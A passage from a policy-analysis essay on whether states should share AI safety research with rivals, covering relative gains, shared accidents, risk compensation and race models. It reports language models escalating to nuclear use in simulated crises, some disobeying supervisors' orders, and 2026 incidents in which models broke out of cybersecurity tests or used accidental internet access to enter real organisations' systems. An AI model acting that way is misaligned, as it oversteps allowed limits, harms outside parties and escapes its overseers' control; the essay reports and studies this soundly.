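That is still 200,000 drones at the hypothetical price of $2,000 each. But it adds only 0.1 percent to a budget of $400 billion, and a rival that gains from the same method can match it, as in Morrow's argument about trade. The result depends mainly on the share of the extra output that the government spends on arms:

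| Share of the extra output spent on arms | Extra arms spending per year | Increase in a $400 billion budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.4 billion | 0.1% |
| 7% | $1.4 billion | 0.35% |
| 35% | $7 billion | 1.75% |
| 100% | $20 billion | 5% |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 2024 military spending at 3.4 percent of GDP in the United States, 1.7 percent in China and 7.1 percent in Russia. The share can grow quickly in a major war. In the United States it rose from under 2 percent in 1940 to more than a third in 1944.

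This share corresponds to the conversion rate λ in the example of states A and B, where B could gain from war only if λ exceeded about 0.23. At peacetime levels of spending, the share is far below that threshold. A state that mobilised its economy as the United States did in the 1940s would exceed the threshold, but its rival would see the mobilisation and could respond.

The money also takes time to become weapons. Businesses first have to adopt the method, and the government then has to collect the taxes and pass a budget. In its 2025 assessment of weapon programmes, the US Government Accountability Office found that major programmes take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first version. A government can buy small drones within months, but a productivity gain in 2026 might not lead to new ships or aircraft until around 2040.

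Some economic output adds more to military strength than other output. Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that GDP exaggerates the power of populous countries, because they need much of their output to feed, police and care for their own people. As a rough correction, he multiplied GDP by GDP per person, and found that the result predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than GDP alone. On this measure, a method that raises GDP by raising output per person adds more power than population growth that raises GDP by the same amount. A productivity gain of 0.1 percent would raise Beckley's index by about 0.2 percent, which is still small.

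### Why adoption may matter more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks technology changes the balance of power mainly through wide use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares three industrial revolutions and argues against the common view that countries lead by dominating the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries, which depended on a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan excelled at making memory chips and consumer electronics, but American businesses adopted computers more widely.

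If Ding is right, a method that makes AI dependable enough for thousands of ordinary factories and clinics could do more for a country's power than a breakthrough model. Reliability research would then be among the more valuable things a country could share with a rival. China may have particular use for it, since Ding argued in *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023) that China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it through its economy. Its government is trying to change this with the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

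However, Ding attributes slow adoption to a shortage of skills and institutions, which a published method doesn't supply. His theory also implies long delays. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors drove only about half of American factory machinery by 1920, because owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe found a similar delay in warfare. Electricity changed armed forces broadly but late, largely through its effects on industry, and the change favored countries with strong domestic electrical industries.

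Ding's argument rests on only three historical cases, and software such as ChatGPT spreads much faster than electric motors did. But the argument concerns organisations, such as hospitals, reorganising their work around a technology, not individuals trying it.

### When the fixed-share arithmetic misleads

The 0.002 percent figure leaves out any method that reaches the armed forces directly. If Chinese engineers copy the American laboratory's method into drones the army already owns, the military gain does not depend on growth in GDP or the defence budget.

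It also assumes that output rises once and stays there. In the $20 trillion economy, a single rise of 0.1 percent would give defence a total of $4 billion over ten years. If a method instead added 0.1 percentage points to growth every year, the total would be about $22 billion. Few single methods could raise growth that much every year, but a steady exchange of research might.

The arithmetic could fail altogether if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose that each improvement in AI helps researchers make a further improvement worth a fraction ρ of the first, and that this one leads to another in the same proportion. The total gain is then 0.1/(1 − ρ) percent of GDP:

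| ρ | Total gain in GDP | Extra defence spending per year at a 2% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | $0.4 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | $0.8 billion |
| 0.9 | 1% | $4 billion |
| 1 or more | No limit in the formula | Depends on what stops the process |

Some of this feedback already exists. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal evidence. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to AI, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about the cause. If all of the increase came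 from AI, a doubling would correspond loosely to a ρ of 0.5, and the range to values between about 0.2 and 0.7.

The fraction may not stay constant, because better AI could contribute more to the next round of research. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI describes agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks of a few days, but expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress behind such measures. Faster research would also take time to affect GDP. According to CNAS, some AI company leaders foresee growth of 10 to 20 percent a year, while economists tend to expect physical limits and slow adoption to hold growth back.

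Faster progress also strengthens RAND's argument that a lead of a few months is worth protecting, but mainly when the lead is in methods that help AI do AI research. Training that makes a coding agent work reliably for several hours may be one such method, but a better way to keep a medical chatbot from inventing facts probably isn't.

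## Accidents that harm both sides, and accidents that harm only one

The main reason for a state to share a safety method with a rival, despite what the rival might gain from it, is that the rival's accidents may harm that state too. Whether they do depends on the kind of accident.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust its software. These were private accidents, because they harmed only the side that ran the system. Iraq may even have benefited, since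 an army that fears shooting down its own pilots will hold its fire more often. If Iraqi engineers had known how to correct the software, sharing the correction would have helped only the coalition.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and ground radars would soon have shown no missiles, so it is hard to say how close this came to war. But a war would have been a shared accident, one that harms both sides. The United States therefore had a selfish interest in better Soviet satellites, even though they would also have made the Soviet Union harder to surprise.

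A third case fits neither class. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Nearly all the harm fell on Iran, which therefore had more reason than the United States to want American crews to identify aircraft correctly.

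The Patriot crews and the crew of the *Vincennes* made much the same mistake when they took harmless aircraft for attackers. Which side suffered depended on whose aircraft it was. A method that prevents such mistakes works in all these cases, so a state that shares it cannot limit it to accidents that would have harmed its own people.

### Adding accidents to the worked example

In the earlier example, with full conversion into arms (λ = 1) and a cost of war of 5 percent (c = 5%), sharing leaves state A 3.3 units worse off, because it gains 5 but has to concede 8.3 to state B. That calculation did not include accidents that harm both sides. Suppose one of B's systems has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident in which each side loses 50 units, and the method reduces that chance to 2 percent.

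- A's expected loss from accidents without sharing: 10% × 50 = 5
- A's expected loss with sharing: 2% × 50 = 1
- A's saving: 5 − 1 = 4
- A's net gain from sharing: 5 + 4 − 8.3 = 0.7

Preventing the accident turns a net loss of 3.3 into a small gain, but only because A is among the victims. A already has the method, so sharing it prevents accidents only in B's systems. The next table varies who suffers when B's system fails. Its last column assumes that both states turn whatever they save into arms, which changes how much A must concede.

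| Who suffers when B's system fails | Average saving (A, B) | A's net gain if savings stay out of arms | A's net gain if savings become arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0, 0 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| B only, as when an army shoots down its own aircraft | 0, 4 | −3.3 | −8.5 |
| Both, as when a false alarm starts a war | 4, 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| A only, as when B shoots down A's airliner | 4, 0 | 0.7 | 6.2 |

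If A prevents accidents that harm only B, A gains nothing and may strengthen B, because B keeps aircraft and soldiers that it can use in the next confrontation.

The saving also has limits. If B can dictate the terms, A concedes 19.3 units by sharing. Even a method that removed the accident risk completely would save A only 5 units, leaving it with a net loss of 14.3. But if war would destroy 20 percent of what the two own, B cannot extract anything and A gains 9 units instead of 5. The second case is closer to the position of two nuclear powers.

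### How one side's failure reaches the other

The 1983 alarm came from misread sensor data, and simple arithmetic supports Petrov's doubts about it. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. An alarm then has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. An AI system that raised a tenth as many false alarms would make each alarm more believable and give tired officers far fewer chances to make the wrong call.

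An unintended attack can happen even when nobody has misread anything. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. It killed nobody, and Pakistan did not fire back. India took two days to admit the mistake and later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. No AI was involved, but if an autonomous weapon crossed a border by mistake, the other government would likewise have to decide within minutes whether the attack was deliberate.

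Two automated forces can also cause an accident together even when each works as its designers intended. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*. One program charged slightly less than its competitor, and the other charged 1.27 times as much as the first. Each round raised both prices by about 27 percent, until the book cost more than $23 million. Military systems could raise alert levels in the same way. If A's system always responds with r times B's level of alert, and B's with s times A's, each exchange multiplies the level by r × s. The crisis fades if r × s is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1. At the booksellers' rates, the alert level would be nearly eleven times as high after ten exchanges.

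Making either system more reliable does not change r or s. To change them, the two sides would have to compare how their systems respond, or build in a pause in which people can intervene. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, describe a related danger. If machines replace soldiers, governments lose fewer of their own people in small conflicts, so they may start more of them, and small conflicts between major powers can grow. This harm comes from weapons that work, so a reliability method that A shares could increase it.

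Finally, a system can escape its operator's control and act against the rival without orders. The rivalry may make such failures more common. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Sarah Kreps worries more about misjudgement during a long period when neither side knows what the other's AI can do, and thinks a faster, more open race might be safer. On either view, a government has reason to care about what happens inside its rival's laboratories.

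### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that advises commanders could contribute to an accident if it tends to recommend escalation. Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first tests of this tendency in 2024. They had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented countries, while another model worked out the consequences of each decision. The players could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise the results in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated at the start to a statistically significant degree. Some escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. These models are now long out of date, but in 2025 Xu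 and colleagues reported similar behaviour in 12 newer ones and found that better reasoning did not prevent it. Some of the newer models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied longer crises, in which each side could build a reputation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers, over 329 turns. In each turn both players worked through the same steps without seeing the other's choice:

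1. Assess the situation and the opponent.
2. Predict the opponent's next move.
3. Announce an intention, and choose an action that need not match it.

The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act. Only that player knew it was an accident.

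Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 percent of the games. Claude used at least battlefield nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of the simulated accidents. GPT-5.2 had meant to issue a final warning in one of those games and to conduct a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other, so the accidents completed escalations that were already far advanced.

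At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. An accident rate of roughly 6 percent per decision would produce that figure if every game had the average length of about 31 decisions. Because small error rates add up over a long crisis, halving the rate, as the American laboratory's method might, would still leave an accident in about 62 percent of games. Cutting the rate to a tenth of its original level would leave one in 17 percent.

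The game may have encouraged escalation. It cast the players as leaders with assigned personalities, and in 12 of the games a deadline threatened the losing side with final defeat. GPT-5.2 was restrained without a deadline and far more aggressive with one. A newer study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked models for one recommendation at a time and found them much less inclined to recommend nuclear war. It put 151 scenarios, written with the help of experts, to eight models from American and Chinese developers. It varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

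In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent. Part of the difference from Payne's results arises because the two studies count differently. A model that chose nuclear use 2 percent of the time, independently on each of about 16 turns, would choose it at least once in 27 percent of games. That is still far below Payne's 64 percent, so the contest itself probably made the models more aggressive.

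The answers were also inconsistent. All five agreed on only 43 percent of crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could get very different advice. But Gemini, the most consistent model in crises, also recommended using nuclear weapons most often. A method that made a rival's model more consistent could therefore make it give dangerous advice consistently, unless the method also changed what the model recommended.

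Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and some governments' doctrine may actually call for a nuclear threat. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. None of these studies shows how often commanders would follow such advice. They do show that models from both countries can fail this way, which gives each government a reason to want the other's models tested.

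### Models that entered real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test of their ability to find and exploit security weaknesses. The models then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test.

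In response, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the company found only in August because its first search had missed some records. In all four cases the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected the test to the internet by mistake. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

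Google's case was similar. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the security firm Irregular was testing Gemini models in May when the models got onto the open web and entered three companies' servers, reportedly without taking any information. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

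A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives some idea of how often this can happen. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. That is 21 percent, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. The testers had switched off the safeguards in Anthropic's general-release models, so ordinary users would presumably see such behaviour much less often. A military that wanted a model for cyberattacks might also switch off those safeguards.

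The OpenAI models forced their way out, but the models in the accidental cases had an open connection, and better network security would have stopped them without any advance in AI safety. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames two alignment problems as well as the company's own security. The models engaged in motivated reasoning, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Alignment research could help with both problems, and it would benefit the organisations that suffer from such failures in any country.

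No developer has reported a model entering a rival government's systems. If one of these models had entered a Chinese power company's systems, Chinese investigators would have found that a program good at breaking into networks had intruded from American servers, and would have had little reason to think it was an accident. The proposed channel for reporting AI incidents would have helped only if the developer knew what had happened, and Anthropic took seven months to find the January case.

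The reaction in China to the OpenAI incident was fairly calm. A commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, compared the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. It accepted that the models had no malicious intent and blamed the United States for paying too little attention to safety. But the victim was not Chinese, and OpenAI had explained itself publicly, so this is weak evidence of how China would respond to an intrusion into its own networks.

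American networks are exposed to failures of Chinese AI too. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, and calls for direct channels for American and Chinese companies and researchers to share safety information.

### What governments say they fear

In November 2024, Biden and Xi backed human control of nuclear weapons and called for prudent development of military AI. Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states that have committed to human control, all except Israel and North Korea. Such a commitment addresses the simplest path to a shared accident, in which a machine launches the weapons, but not the path of 1983, when a person was in charge throughout and the danger came from a false satellite warning. A government could keep the commitment and still give its leaders a false warning or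 a language model's poor advice.

China's official press has since described the danger more broadly. The *Qiushi* essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), published on 16 November, warns that AI-assisted command systems leave less time for decisions and that an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict. It also says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop its own goals and threaten human survival. It argues that no country can manage these risks alone because they cross borders. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe.

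The essay also calls for open sharing of technology for trustworthy AI and for identifying risks. This appeal is partly self-interested, since China would gain from sharing if American research is ahead, and the essay attacks export controls as well. But the essay acknowledges that falling trust between the major powers obstructs cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment, and it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. Building trust that way could take years and would do little in the meantime to prevent a false alarm.

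Five days after the essay appeared, the member states of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work on rules for autonomous weapons within two years. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. Some of the states most likely to cause a shared accident were among the least willing to accept limits on their weapons, perhaps because they fear losing a military advantage even more than they fear an accident.

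Binding rules would also be hard to enforce. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement can show how an autonomous weapon will behave, so a state would have trouble confirming that its rival's weapons were as safe as claimed.

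### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Nobody knows whether the chance of a shared accident is 10 percent, and a small error could reverse the net gain of 0.7 units. If sharing cut the risk to 4 percent instead of 2, A would save 3 units and end up 0.3 units worse off overall. A sceptical government might prefer to leave such speculation out of its decision.

Leaving the accident out, however, means assuming that sharing would not reduce the risk, which is also a guess. A government that fears relative gains likewise has to guess the conversion rate λ and the cost of war c. A can avoid part of the problem by calculating how large the reduction in risk would have to be to make up a loss of 3.3 units. If A would lose 50 units in an accident, sharing must lower the chance of one by 6.6 percentage points. If A would lose 100, 3.3 points are enough. If A would lose only 10, sharing must lower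 the chance by 33 points, and A can safely conclude that the method isn't worth sharing to reduce the risk of an accident.

The historical record rules out few estimates of the risk that a false alarm will start a nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no false alarm has started a war between them. If the risk had been 10 percent per decade, the chance of avoiding such a war for those 77 years would still have been about 44 percent. At 2 percent per decade, it would have been 86 percent. The record favours the lower figure by only about two to one, and it covers a period with far less automation.

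A better estimate would break the accident into steps, using measurements where possible. Suppose that in ten years, ten of B's systems malfunction in a way that affects A, that A mistakes one in ten of these malfunctions for an attack, and that one in ten of those mistakes leads to a costly conflict. The chance of at least one such conflict is then about 10 percent. Tests like the British one can help to estimate the number of malfunctions, but their results depend heavily on the conditions. The institute saw unsanctioned actions in about one run in five, whereas Anthropic's first search found three incidents among roughly 141,000 records, though many of those records may never have involved a working connection. The other two figures depend on how people behave in a crisis, and experiments are much less useful for estimating them.

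A method would have to prevent eight of the ten malfunctions to reduce the risk to 2 percent. The American laboratory's method halves failures, so it would prevent five. The risk would fall to about 5 percent, and A would still lose roughly 0.9 units by sharing.

A working alert channel could give the two governments the same reduction. If it meant that A mistook only one malfunction in 50 for an attack, instead of one in ten, the chance of a conflict would also fall to about 2 percent. B would gain no technology, so A would have no extra demands to fear. Once the channel existed, the method could save A at most 1 more unit from this kind of accident, less than the 3.3 it loses. A therefore has more reason to share methods against accidents that a telephone call cannot stop, such as an exchange of fire between two automated forces that ends before anyone can call.

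## When safer systems are used more dangerously

The figures for states A and B assume that B keeps using its systems the same way once they are safer. Suppose B's army flies 1,000 drone missions a month and one in 200 ends in a malfunction, for a total of 5 a month. A method that halves the malfunction rate would reduce the total to 2.5. But if commanders trust the improved drones enough to fly 2,000 missions, the total returns to 5, and at 3,000 missions it reaches 7.5. B's army then flies two or three times as many missions as before, and A faces at least as many accidents.

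When people use a system more dangerously because it has become safer, economists call it risk compensation. Even a little of it can undo the case for sharing a safety method. In the earlier example of a shared accident, sharing the method cut the risk by 8 percentage points but left A only 0.7 units ahead, and A needed 6.6 of those points to break even. If riskier use cancels more than about a sixth of the improvement, A does better to keep the method to itself, even before counting any power that B gains from the riskier use.

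### Peltzman's drivers

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in 1975 and concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). On this account, drivers who were more likely to survive a crash drove less carefully, so the new features saved some people inside the cars but more people outside them died. Pedestrians and cyclists were in much the same position as state A, since they shared the danger and gained nothing from faster driving.

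According to Keeler's *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (1993), Peltzman was developing an idea that Lester Lave and W. E. Weber had set out in 1970. In his monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking, and argued that regulation had led drivers to offset its benefits.

Critics soon challenged both the data and the theory. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and the new design standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths, and questioned whether drivers have a "demand for risk" at all. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found that the safety laws appeared to have saved many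 lives, with little or no sign that drivers had offset the benefit by driving more dangerously.

Ordinary drivers therefore probably compensate much less than Peltzman thought. But they have little to gain from driving recklessly, apart from arriving a few minutes earlier. In 2007, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found much stronger evidence of compensation among NASCAR drivers, who can win a race by going slightly faster. A military competing with a rival is more like a NASCAR driver than an ordinary driver.

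### How far a developer goes

A simple model shows when compensation should be large. A developer decides how capable to make an AI system, or how widely to use it. Call this C, and measure it by what it is worth to the developer. Other people have already done an amount S of safety work. The chance that the system causes no disaster is e^(−C/S), so it falls as C rises and improves with S. A disaster is worth 0 to the developer, and having no such system is worth k. The developer chooses C to maximise

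e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the second factor by a proportion 1/(C + k) for each unit added, and lowers the first by a proportion 1/S. The developer should keep going until the two are equal, which happens at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, it should not build the system at all. With k = 1, the results are as follows:

| Safety work S | Capability chosen, C | Chance of no disaster | Developer's expected value | Chance of no disaster if C cannot exceed 1 |
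|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.21 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1.89 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3.33 | 0.88 |

If nothing limits C, every doubling of safety work makes a disaster more likely. The developer is still acting rationally, because its expected value rises each time. But a rival that would suffer in the same disaster gets none of that value, and safety research leaves it facing both a greater risk of disaster and a more capable opponent.

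The result depends heavily on k. If the developer thinks that going without the system would be as bad as the disaster, k is 0 and the chance of no disaster is 37 percent however much safety work anyone does. If it thinks that going without would be even worse, as a government might if it expects to lose a war without its AI weapons, safety work helps. With k = −1, the chance of no disaster rises from 14 percent to 22 and then 29 percent as S goes from 1 to 2 to 4. In this model, sharing safety research raises the risk from a state that is fairly content without the system and lowers the risk from a desperate one, although the desperate state remains far more dangerous.

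The formula also assumes that safety work makes ambitious systems safer in the same proportion as modest ones, which may not be true of some methods. Suppose S is 2 and the developer has chosen C = 1. A new method in effect doubles S for the first unit of capability but leaves further capability as dangerous as before. The developer then has no reason to go beyond C = 1, and the chance of no disaster rises from 0.61 to 0.78. A laboratory that worries about compensation should therefore prefer methods that make its rival's current systems safer over methods that would make much more powerful systems acceptable.

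In the model, every disaster is equally bad. The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) drops that assumption and compares safety measures to a climber's chalk. The chalk prevents an early slip, so the climber is higher up when she finally falls. If a method halved a 10 percent risk of an accident but raised A's loss in an accident from 50 units to 150, A's expected loss would rise from 5 units to 7.5. The analogy works only if an accident eventually happens, so it doesn't apply to a method that prevents the failure altogether or gives people time to find one that does.

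### A military that already fields all it can

In the last column of the table, something other than fear of accidents keeps C at or below 1. Once the developer reaches that limit, raising S from 2 to 4 lifts the chance of no disaster from 0.61 to 0.78, because the developer cannot raise C any further.

This case fits a military that already fields all it can. An army at war may be short of components, operators or launch sites. If those shortages, rather than accidents, limit how many drones it uses, safer drones would not lead it to use more. A rival that shared a safety method with such an army would prevent accidents, and the army would gain only the gradual improvement in performance that comes with fewer failures. The unlimited case fits an army that keeps weapons in storage until they pass a fielding threshold. There was a similar worry that better safeguards might let Pakistan keep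 its nuclear weapons closer to readiness.

Compensation therefore happens only if risk was already making people hold back. If AI companies and armed forces are already going as fast as money and technology allow, safety research can't make them less cautious. That may describe much of AI development today, but it could change. If future systems promised enormous benefits but carried obvious risks, developers might hold back a great deal, and each safety advance would then lead them to hold back less.

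The limit can also change. Suppose A shares a method that raises S from 2 to 4 while B's factories limit C to 1, and a few years later B can reach 3. With the method, B expands to 3 and the chance of no disaster falls to 0.47, whereas without it B would have stayed at 1, with a chance of 0.61. Sharing would have made A safer at first but less safe later, although A might use the time in between to find other protection.

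Aviation has gone through both phases. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the earliest prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Safer aeroplanes at first led to more flying and more deaths, but flights later became so safe that further growth in flying could not cancel the improvement. In the last column of the table, the chance of no disaster likewise falls from 1 to 0.61 and then recovers.

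A regulator can deliberately limit how much a company uses added safety to go faster. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research, and customers. If the extra computing power for safety is taken from the customers' share, every new capability still arrives on its original date and the company cannot use the added safety to go faster. This cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in the main scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in a milder one. Because the starting probabilities are assumptions, the reason for the reduction matters more than its size.

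Two states could try to agree on a limit. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager model a pact in which the state that is behind promises not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because the leader can stop sharing if the other state breaks its promise. It would still be hard to apply to autonomous weapons, since A would have to find out what B had fielded.

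### Two states in a race

A state with a rival has another reason to use a safety gain to build more capable systems, because doing so might win it the race. Researchers often describe this choice as a safety-performance trade-off, a curve showing the best performance a developer can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises the whole curve, and the developer decides how much of the improvement to take as safety and how much as performance.

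Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of such a model with Trager and others, finds that competition can cancel the entire safety benefit of a breakthrough. Small breakthroughs may not make developers any safer, but one large enough to take them to the limit of what they can build does. A breakthrough can also increase the total risk, though the group thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. It would happen only if the safety method worked at every level of performance and a particular rule decided who wins.

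A 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, looks at states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. According to the summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of safety measures when neither competitor is yet deploying the riskiest technologies. That is the condition of prior restraint again. The paper also finds that what happens when the weaker state catches up depends on how hostile the two are:

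- If they are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state is far behind, it leaves the risky technology alone until it catches up. Helping it to catch up could then bring the technology into use.
- If they are very hostile and the gap is fairly small, the weaker state cuts corners in the hope of getting ahead. The shared risk falls if it catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

A method that improved both safety and capability could therefore make a bitter rival less reckless and a milder one more so.

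Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, focus on a race's decisiveness, which is how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. In their model, each state has a research capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of using the technology without a disaster. Each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. A state with a performance lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where m is the decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, that is 52 percent if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10 and over 99 percent if m is 50. In a decisive race, a state can greatly improve its chance of winning by giving up a little safety, and the risk of disaster usually rises.

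In the model's extreme case, the slightest lead guarantees victory and both states know each other's capabilities. The leader's level of safety then equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity between the two states, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state minds losing to its rival. If enmity is 0.9, a gap of 0.45 produces a 50 percent risk of disaster, and a gap of 0.36 produces a 60 percent risk. Rivals with equal capabilities take no precautions.

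Emery-Xu and colleagues hold fixed the amount of performance lost for each unit of safety, but the formula is easy to extend. If a shared method halved that loss, the effect would be the same as doubling the gap. Suppose the method also helped the weaker state enough to narrow the real gap from 0.45 to 0.36. The risk would still fall from 50 to 20 percent, because the smaller performance loss would outweigh the closer competition. If the two states ended up level, however, the smaller loss would make no difference, since each would still give up all its safety to get ahead.

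This result conflicts with *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which a very hostile rival becomes safer by catching up. The two models make different assumptions about what a state can gain by gambling, and no one has tested which assumption fits the United States and China. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a historical illustration. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries kept publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, success looked achievable, and the American project had become secretive and hurried. The history fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then.

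Safety research can also slow a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk a shared disaster whenever the more advanced one exceeds a steadily rising safety threshold. The firms race if exceeding the threshold carries little danger, pace themselves if it carries a lot, and may do either in between. Reducing that danger can therefore tip them into racing, which is risk compensation. Making the threshold rise faster has the opposite effect, because a firm that pauses has less time to wait. The model concerns companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China. It suggests that sharing a method that makes reckless development survivable is worse than sharing one that shortens the wait for safe development.

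### Experiments on racing and risk

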